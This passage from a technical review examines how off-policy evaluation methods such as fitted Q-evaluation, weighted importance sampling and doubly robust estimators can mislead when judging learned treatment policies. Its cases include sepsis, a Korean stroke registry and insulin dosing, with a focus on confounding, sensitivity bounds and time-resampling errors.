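| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| The learning algorithm's own value estimates | below 0.3 |

The learning algorithm's own estimates do badly partly because the algorithm, like the model in the 2018 test, is used both to select the policy and to estimate its value. FQE removes this source of overestimation by holding the policy fixed and fitting a new regression to estimate its value.

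Tang and Wiens also tried ranking policies by *temporal-difference error*, the gap between a prediction at one step and the reward plus the discounted prediction at the next. That correlation was also below 0.3. A small gap means that predictions are consistent from step to step, but they can all be wrong. In the sepsis problem, where the only reward comes at the end, a regression that predicts zero everywhere has no temporal-difference error at the first 12 steps of a 13-step stay.

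Ranking policies is easier than estimating their values because an error that is the same for every policy doesn't change their order. Suppose three policies have true values of 50, 55 and 60, and FQE estimates them at 70, 75 and 80. The ranking is correct even though every estimate is 20 points too high. But if the clinicians' current care has a true value of 65, even the best of the three policies is worse, although its estimate of 80 suggests it is much better. A good ranking can therefore help researchers choose among candidates without showing that any of them would improve care.

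An estimator with a correlation of 0.89 can also lead to a poor choice of policy. If it ranks the best of ten policies fifth and orders the other nine correctly, the correlation is still 0.88.

The result may well not carry over to hospital records. A simulator can provide a complete patient state and as many patients as the researchers need. Tang and Wiens's simulator has only eight possible treatments (combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation), so each one appears more often in the data than it would with more treatments. Its simulated clinicians do not respond to signs missing from the record.

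That last difference matters for ranking because confounding affects some policies more than others. Unrecorded severity makes vasopressors look harmful, so the regression undervalues each policy roughly in proportion to how much vasopressor the policy gives. These errors do not cancel when policies are compared, so the policy that gives the least vasopressor can rank first.

### How the regression goes wrong

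FQE has to predict the outcomes of treatments that clinicians may never have given to patients in a particular state. Suppose 60%, 70% and 80% of patients survived at the three lowest dose levels, and nobody received the two highest. A straight line through these points predicts 100% survival at the highest level. The true rate could be 50% if that dose causes harm, but the records contain no outcomes at that dose that could correct the prediction.

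The November 2026 study *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* includes a policy that always picks the treatment with the highest predicted value. Its FQE estimate was 0.684, with a 95% interval of 0.675 to 0.694, although its ESS was only 1.09 out of 500 patients. The interval is misleadingly narrow because the researchers resampled the test patients but kept the fitted regression fixed, which leaves out any error in the regression.

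Errors also pass back from later steps to earlier ones. If each round of regression overestimates by an average of ε, the error in the value at the start of a T-step stay is:

ε × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

With ε at 2 points, γ at 0.99 and 13 steps, the total is about 24.5 points. On a scale from −100 to +100, that equals about 12 percentage points of survival. The effect is still worse with importance weights, where errors in the probabilities multiply.

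However, FQE's errors can also multiply. Suppose the regression predicts a value of θ × dose, every recorded dose is 1, and the target policy always gives a dose of 2. If every reward is zero, the true value is zero. But the training target for a dose of 1 is γ × 2θ, so with γ = 0.99, θ is multiplied by 1.98 in every round. Starting from θ = 1, it passes 900 after ten rounds. Overestimates can also be large in practice, ranging from 5-fold to 131-fold in the stroke registry described in the next section.

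A third failure occurs when the regression cannot fit the shape of the true values. Imagine that survival at five dose levels is 50%, 70%, 80%, 70% and 50%, with equal numbers of patients at each. The best-fitting straight line is flat at 64%. It undervalues the best dose by 16 percentage points and overvalues the highest dose by 14, and data from more patients would not correct these errors. A flexible neural network can fit the curve, but its estimates may also be more erratic at doses that no one received.

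Choosing between a simple and a flexible regression is difficult because there are no outcomes under the target policy to test them against. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* describes tuning evaluation methods as even less studied than tuning the policies they evaluate.

### Opposite signs for random dosing

In the November 2026 study, FQE and the weighted doubly robust estimator gave opposite signs for two policies: random dosing and a neural network trained on outcomes. The rewards were +1 for survival and −1 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

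| Policy | DR | FQE | ESS (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dosing | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Language model with no training on the records | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Neural network trained on outcomes | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| The study's preferred policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The impossible DR estimate for random dosing is FQE's 0.395 minus an importance-weighted correction of about 1.89. By the end of the stay, one patient accounted for 98.8% of the total weight. The bootstrap interval runs from −1.996 to 0.838, as one would expect if the estimate changes completely when a sample omits that patient.

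FQE's figure is at least possible. If stays were as long as in the records, it would correspond to a mortality of about 28%, compared with 15.2% among the test patients. That is believable for random vasopressor doses, but the estimate relies on predictions for treatments that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. FQE also ranks the untrained language model below random dosing, whereas DR ranks it well above.

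Both methods rank the study's preferred policy as best. One ranks the neural network trained on outcomes above the clinicians, and the other ranks it below them. The network's two estimates differ by more than five times the 0.214 gain that the study reports for its preferred policy.

At a second hospital, the researchers made the weights more even by blending each policy with their estimate of the clinicians' policy. The two methods then gave positive values for every policy. The DR estimate was 0.330 for both random dosing and the clinicians, but the random dosing figure is for a mixture of random dosing and ordinary care. The preferred policy's gain over the clinicians shrank to 0.058, with an interval that included zero. Blending makes a policy easier to evaluate by bringing it closer to current practice, so the result is weaker evidence about the original policy.

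### Valuing the clinicians' own policy

The clinicians' policy is the one policy whose value researchers know. Apart from chance variation, its value is the average return of the patients the clinicians treated. If an estimator cannot reproduce this figure, there is little reason to trust its estimates for other policies.

The November 2026 study reports enough to try this. With 15.2% mortality and an average of 9.6 steps per patient, the clinicians' value should be about 0.64. DR gave a close estimate of 0.667, while FQE gave 0.567, about 0.07 too low. FQE's error on the clinicians' value was more than half as large as the 0.118 gain it estimated for the preferred policy. The comparison between the two policies still holds if FQE undervalues both equally, but that isn't guaranteed.

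DR's better result is less impressive than it looks. When the target policy is the estimated behaviour policy, every importance weight is 1, and the doubly robust formula can be rearranged as:

DR estimate = average observed return + average over patients of [ sum over t of γᵗ⁻¹ × ( V̂(s(t)) − Q̂(s(t), a(t)) ) ]

V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the treatments that clinicians are likely to give. If the behaviour probabilities are right, the second term is therefore close to zero, however bad the regression is. WIS passes the check even more easily, because with equal weights it is the average observed return. The check is hard for FQE to pass, but the other two estimators pass it almost automatically.

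Evaluating a separately trained imitation of the clinicians is a harder test for the weighted methods. The November 2026 study trained a second network with the same design as its behaviour model but a different random starting point, then made its choices slightly more decisive. This policy's true value should be near 0.64. FQE gave 0.583, and DR gave −0.481. In Luo and colleagues' study, the imitation policy scored 86.66 under WIS and −0.54 under DR, against an observed return of 61.54. Taken literally, the WIS score means almost every patient would survive, and the DR score means about half would die. In one subgroup whose risk fell steadily, WIS gave the imitation policy −83.90, against an observed return of 67.49.

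The check also raises questions about a dosing study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, May 2026), which reported that its learned policy outperformed the clinicians under three estimators.

| Estimator | Clinicians | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| FQE | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

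The new policy comes out ahead under all three estimators, but their estimates of the value of the clinicians' care differ by about nine points, nearly 14 times the largest reported gain. The scales should be comparable, because Purwanti and colleagues define all three as estimates of the same discounted return.

The FQE figure of 17.76 also looks too high. The final reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, and 73.6% of patients survived, so the final reward averaged about 7.1 before discounting. The rewards for changes in SOFA and lactate would have to add more than ten points per patient to bring the total to 17.76. In Luo and colleagues' data, a reward of similar form added only about a quarter of a point to the clinicians' return. Unless Purwanti and colleagues gave those changes much more weight than Luo and colleagues did, FQE has overestimated the value of ordinary care.

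Poor regression alone would not explain the doubly robust figure of 17.50, because the formula should correct the regression's errors when it is applied to the clinicians' own policy. The behaviour probabilities may be wrong, or the calculations may have used different reward scales. Comparing each estimate with the test patients' average return would show which estimates are wrong.

Passing the check is not enough, because a regression can be accurate for usual care but wrong for new treatments. Luo and colleagues therefore also recommend estimating the value of plainly bad policies, as the 2018 test did. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) later used such policies to choose an evaluation method for insulin dosing. Testing on bad policies can expose a bad estimator, but an estimator that ranks random dosing last may still not show whether a plausible new policy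 is slightly better or slightly worse than current care.

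## A stroke registry in which the estimated benefit disappeared

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026), Kihun Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) to compare a learned policy with doctors' prescribing in a Korean stroke registry. At first the policy appeared slightly better, but the advantage disappeared when Rhee changed the reward to account for how ill patients were at admission.

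### Small gains that depended on the reward

The study covers 44,894 patients admitted to 20 specialist hospitals with an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Rhee grouped their drug treatment into six strategies. Five used antiplatelet drugs or anticoagulants, both of which hinder clotting, with or without a cholesterol-lowering statin. The sixth was conservative care. Each patient had two decision steps, one in the acute phase and one at discharge.

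The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale (mRS) after three months, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward at the end was:

final reward = −mRS ÷ 6, minus 0.3 if the patient died, plus 0.1 if mRS was 0 or 1

Rhee also rewarded improvement in the first 24 hours, but about 80% of records lacked the score needed to calculate this reward, and Rhee set it to zero for those patients.

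With this reward, FQE estimated the policy's gain over the doctors at +0.0069 (p = 0.048). A second reward added a penalty when a patient deteriorated within 72 hours, and the estimated gain rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One mRS point is worth about 0.17 on this scale, so the gains are roughly 0.04 and 0.06 of a point. Rhee considers one full point the smallest difference that matters to a patient.

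The evidence for the first gain was weak from the start. Rhee tried 14 rewards and five algorithm families, though not in every combination. An initial screen found no improvement with any family, and only conservative Q-learning went on to the main comparisons. After correcting for 14 rewards, the second gain is still statistically significant, but the first, with a p-value of 0.048, is not.

Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's three-month mRS from 743 features, and replaced the final reward with −(actual mRS − predicted mRS) ÷ 6. A patient with a predicted score of 4 and an actual score of 3 therefore received a positive reward. In the fullest version, Rhee also subtracted the predicted risk of early deterioration from the penalty.

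| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard, plus deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Prognosis removed from final score, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Prognosis removed from final score, penalty unchanged | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
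| One-year mRS | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year mRS, prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The gain was no longer significant with prognosis removed from both parts (p = 0.291). The one-year results, from 35,744 patients, are the clearest evidence that the reward mattered, because their two intervals don't overlap. The fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033 is much less certain.

The value of −0.0065 is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which removing prognosis reveals the policy's true value. Taken literally, it means that the policy was worse than the doctors. Rhee's headline figure, that confounding in the final score explains 218.6% of the drop from +0.0101 to +0.0025, also comes from this value. Changing the final score lowered the estimate by 0.0167, and changing the penalty then raised it by 0.0090. The percentage divides the first change by the smaller net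 drop, so it is not the share of the gain that was due to confounding.

### How severity can pass for a treatment effect

Suppose 100 patients have mild strokes, 100 have severe ones, and two drugs work equally well. Whichever drug they take, mild cases end with an average mRS of 1 and severe cases with an average of 4. Doctors give drug A to 80 of the mild cases and 20 of the severe ones, and drug B to everyone else.

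1. Patients on drug A have an average mRS of (80 × 1 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 1.6. Those on drug B average 3.4.
2. A regression that ignores severity predicts 1.6 for anyone on A and 3.4 for anyone on B.
3. A learning algorithm that makes the same mistake recommends A for everyone.
4. FQE values this policy at an average mRS of 1.6, compared with 2.5 under the doctors. The apparent gain is 0.9 points, or 0.15 on the reward scale, although the true gain is zero.
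5. If the reward instead uses the difference between actual and expected mRS, the average is zero for both drugs. The apparent gain disappears.

Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding". Confounding by severity usually makes intensive treatment look harmful. But a learning algorithm can pick whichever treatment the less severely ill patients received, so confounding in either direction can make the policy appear to improve outcomes.

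The mistake in step 2 is less obvious in the real study, because the patient's state had 421 features and included stroke severity. A regression that adjusted for severity correctly would predict the same mRS under either drug, 1 or 4 depending on severity, and FQE would find no gain even with the original reward. But the adjustment has to be very accurate. If severity changes the expected mRS by three points, a 2% error in that effect is 0.06 points, as large as the second gain.

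Subtracting a prediction made before treatment cannot change a given policy's true gain, because it takes the same amount from the policy's value and the doctors', since both start with the same patients. The final scores in the two one-year rewards differ only in that one subtracts the average mRS from every patient's score and the other subtracts an individual prediction. The fall from +0.0133 to −0.0004 must therefore come from estimation error or from a change in the policy, which the algorithm learned separately for each reward. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the original gain was not a stable finding.

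Removing prognosis can remove real benefit. Rhee estimated this loss at no more than 27%, and correcting for it would raise the estimated benefit from +0.0033 to only about +0.0045. The loss could be larger, though. Rhee describes the prediction features as available at admission, but the account of how the 421 state features were chosen suggests that the longer list included disability and stroke severity at discharge. If the prediction model used those measures, subtracting its predictions would also remove any benefit of acute treatment that was already visible at discharge. Rhee's simulated check would not reveal this, because it added artificial treatment effects to the three-month score and did not change the discharge measures.

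### Why the E-value was so high

An *E-value* is the minimum strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. If treated patients have RR times the risk of an outcome, then:

E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

A risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of about 3.4. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could explain it.

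Rhee explains that an E-value concerns factors outside the record, whereas severity was in the record and entered through the reward. A researcher who saw an E-value of 18.37 would ask whether doctors had responded to an unrecorded factor that strong. They would not think of severity, because the analysis was supposed to have adjusted for it.

Rhee's E-value calculation was also a problem. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but Rhee had a difference in policy value, so Rhee used exp(gain ÷ standard error) instead. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so this E-value rises even if confounding is unchanged. Rhee's standard error treated the three random seeds as the independent results. Counting all 15 training and test splits instead raises the E-value from 18.37 to 302.43.

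For outcomes on a scale, a common approximation of the risk ratio (RR) is exp(0.91 × d), where d is the effect size in standard deviations. The mRS had a standard deviation of 1.7 in this cohort, so a gain of 0.06 points gives a d of about 0.036, an RR of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. By this calculation, even a weak hidden factor could explain the result. The unusual formula caused at least part of the false reassurance.

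### Extreme weights after two decisions

Importance sampling offered no usable check on FQE. For the policy learned from the standard reward, the ESS was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the cohort, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The weights grew over only two steps, compared with a dozen or more in the sepsis studies.

Judging from the reported figures, the likely cause is rare treatments combined with a poor model of the doctors' behaviour. A two-step weight can be no larger than 1 ÷ (b(1) × b(2)), where b(1) and b(2) are the estimated probabilities of the treatments the patient received. For a weight to reach 9.8 × 10¹⁴, at least one of these probabilities must be about 3 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 30 million) or lower, which is too small to estimate from 45,000 patients.

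Rhee attributes the low effective sample size (ESS) to the policy often recommending an anticoagulant alone, which only 2.5% of patients received at discharge. That would explain some large weights, but two probabilities of 2.5% produce a weight of only 1,600. The behaviour model must have assigned far lower probabilities to the treatments that some patients actually received.

If both reported figures come from the same calculation, the weights were also far too large on average. With an ESS of 93.6, the total weight must be at least √93.6, or about 9.7, times the largest single weight. The average over all patients is then at least 2 × 10¹¹, when correct weights should average about 1.

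With the weights capped at 10, the doubly robust estimate differed from FQE's by 0.055, eight times the gain of +0.0069. After Rhee removed prognosis from the reward, the difference fell to 0.007. Rhee counts this as agreement because it is below a threshold of 0.02, but it is twice the estimated gain of +0.0033.

### FQE as the arbiter

The study therefore depends on FQE, which could not be checked against a known true value. Rhee also compared FQE with the learning algorithms' own value estimates, which were 5 to 131 times larger across about 450 training runs. These direct estimates are known to be optimistic, but the ratios make the size of that bias look more precisely measurable than it is. When the gain estimated by FQE is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio greatly. For example, a direct estimate of 0.05 is 5 times an FQE gain of 0.01 and 125 times a gain of 0.0004.

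Rhee speculates that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to 0.001 to 0.003 under FQE. This would not apply to the AI Clinician, whose developers used WIS instead of direct values.

Two analyses without reinforcement learning also cast doubt on the estimated benefit. In the first, Rhee fitted separate outcome models for patients with and without a statin. Removing prognosis reduced the estimated benefit of statins by 75%, though a small, statistically significant effect remained. This analysis used the same predicted prognosis, so any over-adjustment affects it too. In the second, none of three treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic stroke, the main outcome these drugs are meant to prevent. That is useful evidence about the drugs, but it doesn't estimate the value of the learned policy.

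The study provides little evidence about long sequences of decisions, because 414 of the 421 state features were nearly identical at its two steps. Six of the other seven recorded treatment, and the last was the 24-hour severity score, which most patients lacked. The hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Rhee, the sole author, works for JLK, a medical AI company. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis in another registry. A later section covers the study's six-step checklist along with other proposed diagnostics.

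### When a falling dose means the end of treatment

Removing prognosis from the reward can help only if the record contains the relevant information. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes a case in which the record probably lacks it. Doctors reduce vasopressors when a patient with sepsis recovers, but also when they switch from trying to prolong life to providing comfort care. These MIMIC-III data have no label for the goal of care, so the two decisions can look the same.

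Ren and Liao trained two models on MIMIC-III, MedDT and HCT-RL. MedDT imitates clinicians and uses the patient's earlier doses as input. HCT-RL doesn't use earlier doses and learns partly from estimated outcomes. The FQE estimates were 65.29 for MedDT and 63.43 for HCT-RL, with a spread of about one point across training runs.

The researchers then changed only the lactate values in test patients' records. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate is high. As lactate rose, HCT-RL increased its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 10%, while MedDT reduced its combined dose by about 15% at moderate to high levels. In a second test, on the newer MIMIC-IV database, MedDT recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

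MedDT may have learned this from patients whose doctors were withdrawing treatment. FQE cannot correct for that, because its regression gives the same value to any two patients with the same recorded state and dose. If some are recovering and others are receiving comfort care, the prediction averages the outcomes of both groups. The higher FQE score therefore could not be used to detect the problem with MedDT's response to lactate.

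The palliative explanation is an inference, since the records don't identify the patients whose treatment doctors withdrew. Changing lactate alone can also create combinations of measurements that real patients rarely have. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their tests cannot show which model would lead to better outcomes.

### Bounding the effect of hidden confounding

If a hidden factor's influence could be arbitrarily large, the data would provide almost no information about a new policy's value. *Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on that influence and calculates the lowest and highest values consistent with that limit.

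*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a number called Γ to limit the strength of hidden confounding. Among patients with identical records, a hidden variable can change the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

They focus on cases where hidden factors affect only one decision. For example, undiagnosed heart failure might delay the first antibiotics for sepsis, but the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. A simple bound divides or multiplies the importance-weighted outcomes by Γ. This is too pessimistic because it also adjusts the known outcomes of patients who received the treatment. The tighter method leaves those outcomes unchanged and requires the adjusted probabilities for everyone else to add up to 1.

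In the earlier example, 10 of 100 patients received treatment and 8 of those 10 survived, so the odds of survival among the treated were 4 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds for the other 90, had they been treated, could be as low as 2 to 1 or as high as 8 to 1. The table gives the resulting range of survival rates if everyone were treated, ignoring sampling error.

| Γ | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
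| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 to 1.20 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 1.60 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 3.20 | 0.53 to 0.93 |

In the version of this example with hidden confounding, the true value was 0.53. The tighter range includes it only when Γ reaches 4.

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method in a sepsis simulator with at most five steps. They compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them, using data generated with hidden confounding at a true Γ of 5. Under the tighter bounds, antibiotics were still better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas the simple bounds overlapped once the assumed Γ reached 1.75. This is a good result for a single confounded decision, but the method still relies on importance weights, and the researchers found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

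Hidden confounding at every step is much worse. In an example from the same paper, treatment has no effect and half of all patients survive. At each step, doctors are slightly more likely to treat the patients who will survive. The policy is to treat at every step, and patients who match it are increasingly likely to be future survivors. The share who survive among them is Γ^(T/2) ÷ (1 + Γ^(T/2)), where T is the number of steps. WIS would converge on the following estimates, when the true survival rate is 50%:

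| Γ | 1 step | 5 steps | 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 52% | 61% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 55% | 73% | 93% |
| 2 | 59% | 85% | 99% |

With Γ at 1.2, doctors treat 52% of future survivors and 48% of the others at each step. That difference would be very hard to notice on a ward, but over 13 steps it adds 27 percentage points to estimated survival. Any valid bound for a long stay must be wide enough to allow for this increase, unless researchers assume more about the hidden factor.

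Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, assume that past treatment does not influence the unrecorded factor. This factor can be a fixed trait, such as socioeconomic status, or a new random event at each step. They derive the narrowest range that the data and assumptions allow for a policy's long-run average reward. Their assumption about the unrecorded factor is hard to defend in intensive care, where treatment changes unrecorded aspects of a patient's illness. A long-run average also fits poorly with stays that end in discharge or death. Kallus and Zhou demonstrate the method on a two-state random walk and a three-by-three grid, and recommend using such bounds to guide further data collection or a randomised trial.

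Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, adapted the repeated regressions behind FQE. In each round, the method replaces the average future reward with a pessimistic average. Under their limit on confounding, Λ, this average is:

pessimistic average = α × mean + (1 − α) × mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes

Here α = b + (1 − b)/Λ, and b is the estimated probability of the treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of step as an ordinary update minus a penalty for the worst possible confounder. In the 100-patient example, b is 0.1. With Λ at 2, α is 0.55 and the worst third of outcomes averages 0.4, so the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.62. The estimate is lower than the 0.68 for a Γ of 2 because Γ compares two patients directly, while Λ compares the true odds of treatment with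 the odds estimated from the record, so a Λ of 2 can allow a fourfold difference between patients.

The penalty applies again in every round. In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou found that the worst-case bias increases in proportion to the number of steps if disturbances to the patient's state die away, and exponentially if those disturbances grow.

Their method requires the hidden factor to depend on the past only through the recorded state. They check this indirectly by testing whether earlier states help predict the next one. As a result of this test, they added two earlier states in MIMIC-III. Passing the test doesn't rule out confounding, and Zhao warns against treating the usual assumption about states as proof that confounding is resolved.

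The analyst must also choose Λ. To guide this choice, Bruns-Smith and Zhou removed each recorded feature in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. In the sepsis data, the 90th percentile of these changes was 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48. Choosing Λ this way is reasonable if no hidden factor affects treatment more than the recorded ones do. As they raised Λ, the learned policies moved away from giving fluid alone and towards vasopressors.

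A decision to provide comfort care could matter far more. Suppose doctors give vasopressors to 90% of patients who are receiving full treatment, but to only 5% of patients with identical records who are receiving comfort care. The odds differ by a factor of 171. With Γ that high, the range for the 100-patient example would be 0.10 to 0.98. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises collecting data that resolve the confounding when a range is this wide. For sepsis, that would mean recording when the goal of a patient's care changes.

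## Timing errors that the evaluation shares with the policy

A record that contains everything relevant can still mislead if researchers put its events in the wrong order. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, and researchers usually regroup these events into fixed blocks of time. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that learned policies from existing health records or similar data. Of these, 43 regrouped the data this way, and 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data.

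### A reading taken after the dose

If researchers take the state and the treatment from the same time block, the state can include measurements made after the treatment began. Tang, Yao and colleagues examined this error in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), and Frost and colleagues call it look-ahead bias.

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 52 mmHg at 07:30. A nurse starts norepinephrine at 08:30, and at 11:00 the pressure is 74 mmHg. The treatment falls in the block from 08:00 to 12:00, and the table shows two ways to choose the state paired with it.

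| State taken from | State | Treatment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same block (wrong) | 74, read at 11:00 | Norepinephrine | Pressure after 12:00 |
| Previous block (corrected) | 52, read at 07:30 | Norepinephrine | 74, read at 11:00 |

In the first row, the clinicians seem to have given a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure, and the rise from 52 to 74 is missing. The row also describes a decision that nobody could have made, since the 11:00 reading did not exist at 08:30. The second row uses only what staff knew at 08:00. Jeter and colleagues had raised much the same worry in 2019 about the AI Clinician's four-hour averages. Sun and Tang use the corrected alignment in their comparison of time steps.

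### Why unseen patients do not reveal the error

Researchers normally prepare the test patients' records with the same code as the training records, so a timing error in the training data also affects the evaluation. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with low blood pressure, clinicians give a vasopressor to 50, chosen at random. The drug restores normal pressure in 40 of them, and 36 of those survive. Of the other ten, three survive. Blood pressure stays low in the 50 untreated patients, and 25 of them survive. The drug therefore raises survival from 50% to 78%.

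If the state comes from the same block as the treatment, the 40 patients who responded appear to have had normal pressure when they got the drug. Only the ten treated patients who didn't respond appear to have had low pressure, and 30% of them survived, compared with 50% of the untreated. The drug therefore looks harmful for low blood pressure, and a learning algorithm would withhold it.

| Policy | True survival | Estimate from misaligned data |
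|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' treatment | 64% | 64% |
| Vasopressor for everyone | 78% | 54% |
| Vasopressor only if pressure is normal | 50% | 66% |

The estimate for treating everyone combines 40 patients with a survival rate of 90% and 60 with a rate of 30%. The estimate for the last policy is the same except that the 60 have a rate of 50%. At the bedside, however, all 100 patients would arrive with low pressure and none would get the drug. Importance sampling, WIS, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and the doubly robust estimator all give the same wrong figures because they use the same states.

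The usual checks don't reveal the timing error either. The behaviour probabilities match the recorded treatment rates in each state, and the estimate for the clinicians' own policy is exactly right. The effective sample size (ESS) is higher for the harmful policy (89) than for the best one (25). Adding more patients, or using a second hospital's records processed with the same code, would give the same ranking.

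The example is extreme because the drug's whole effect on blood pressure appears within one block. But unlike unmeasured confounding, this error is easy to look for. Anyone with the original time stamps can check whether a state includes measurements taken after its paired treatment started.

### When the correction reverses cause and effect

Taking the state from the previous block can introduce a different error. Suppose the patient's blood pressure was 70 at 07:30 and fell to 52 at 08:15, shortly before the nurse started norepinephrine. The previous block contains only the reading of 70. The next state is the average of 52 and 74, which is 63. The drug seems to have lowered the pressure from 70 to 63, because the next state includes the reading of 52 that prompted the treatment.

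Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin in 12,238 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in the insulin rate, and low readings followed by a reduction. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. In more than 70% of these pairs, the reading and the response fell into the same block, which reversed their apparent order. Longer blocks made this more common, as expected, because two events 14 minutes apart have about a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour block and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour block.

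Averaging within blocks hid many episodes of abnormal glucose. For example, a dangerously low reading of 3 mmol/L and a reading of 9 average to a normal 6. The blocks also merged separate changes to the insulin rate into a single dose that no clinician had chosen.

Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had shown that such averaging can reverse the estimated effect of a treatment. In their simulation, they varied how strongly the chance of treatment depended on recent measurements, and averaged the measurements over progressively longer windows. With the longest windows and a strong dependence, the fitted models gave the treatment the opposite of its true effect, because averaging had created confounding by removing the values that the decisions were based on. When treatment didn't depend on the measurements, longer windows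 did no harm.

### Insulin policies in simulated patients

To test how regrouping affects a policy's performance, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A trained algorithm adjusted the insulin rate in place of a clinician, at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours, generating 10 million steps of training data.

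The researchers then prepared four versions of these data and trained policies on each. One version kept the original decision times. Another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, even when the dose was just continuing. The other two used blocks of two and four hours, with the state taken from the previous block. The researchers ran the trained policies in the simulator on six patients kept out of training, and compared the results with FQE's predictions. The table shows the results for conservative and implicit Q-learning when the policies faced irregular decision times.

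| Training data | Performance in the simulator | FQE's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Well above the simulated clinician | Fairly accurate |
| A decision every ten minutes | At best slightly above the clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour blocks | No better than the clinician | Far too high |
| Four-hour blocks | Worse than the clinician | Far too high |

Policies trained on four-hour blocks did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original times. With two- and four-hour blocks, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. A hospital that relied on those estimates could have started a trial of a policy that was worse than its current care.

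The FQE regression was fitted to the same training data as the policies, which can itself make its estimates too optimistic. But FQE was fairly accurate when the researchers reused the training data in this way with the original decision times, so reuse cannot fully explain the optimism.

The loss of up to 60% probably has more than one cause. In the simulator, policies made a new decision about once an hour on average in the irregular version and every ten minutes in the regular one. The four-hour policies were never run at four-hour intervals. Some of the loss may therefore come from using the policies on a schedule they weren't trained for, and some from errors in the regrouped data, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

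The simulated clinician's decision times were also random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The experiment tested only FQE. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) explain in *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the study, that importance sampling is problematic when doses can take any value. The hypothetical vasopressor example suggests that importance weights would not have exposed a shared timing error, but the simulation did not test this.

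Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original decision times and accounting for the gaps between them. In FQE, this changes the regression target to:

y = r + γ^Δ × sum over a′ of [ e(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Δ is the time until the next decision, and r includes all rewards received in between. If γ is 0.99 per hour, the method multiplies the predicted future reward by 0.99 after a one-hour gap and by about 0.96 after a four-hour gap. Only one of the 50 studies in their review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

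### Choosing the length of a step

Shorter blocks leave less time for a treatment to affect the measurements grouped with it, but they also add steps to every trajectory. *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation Methods* (Adams, Saria and Rosenblum, 2020) measured this trade-off in simulated records with 257 time points, using a weighting method similar to WIS, a regression method similar to FQE, and a doubly robust method. For all three, most of the error came from bias when steps were long and from variance when they were short. As steps got shorter, variance rose most steeply for the weighting method and least for regression.

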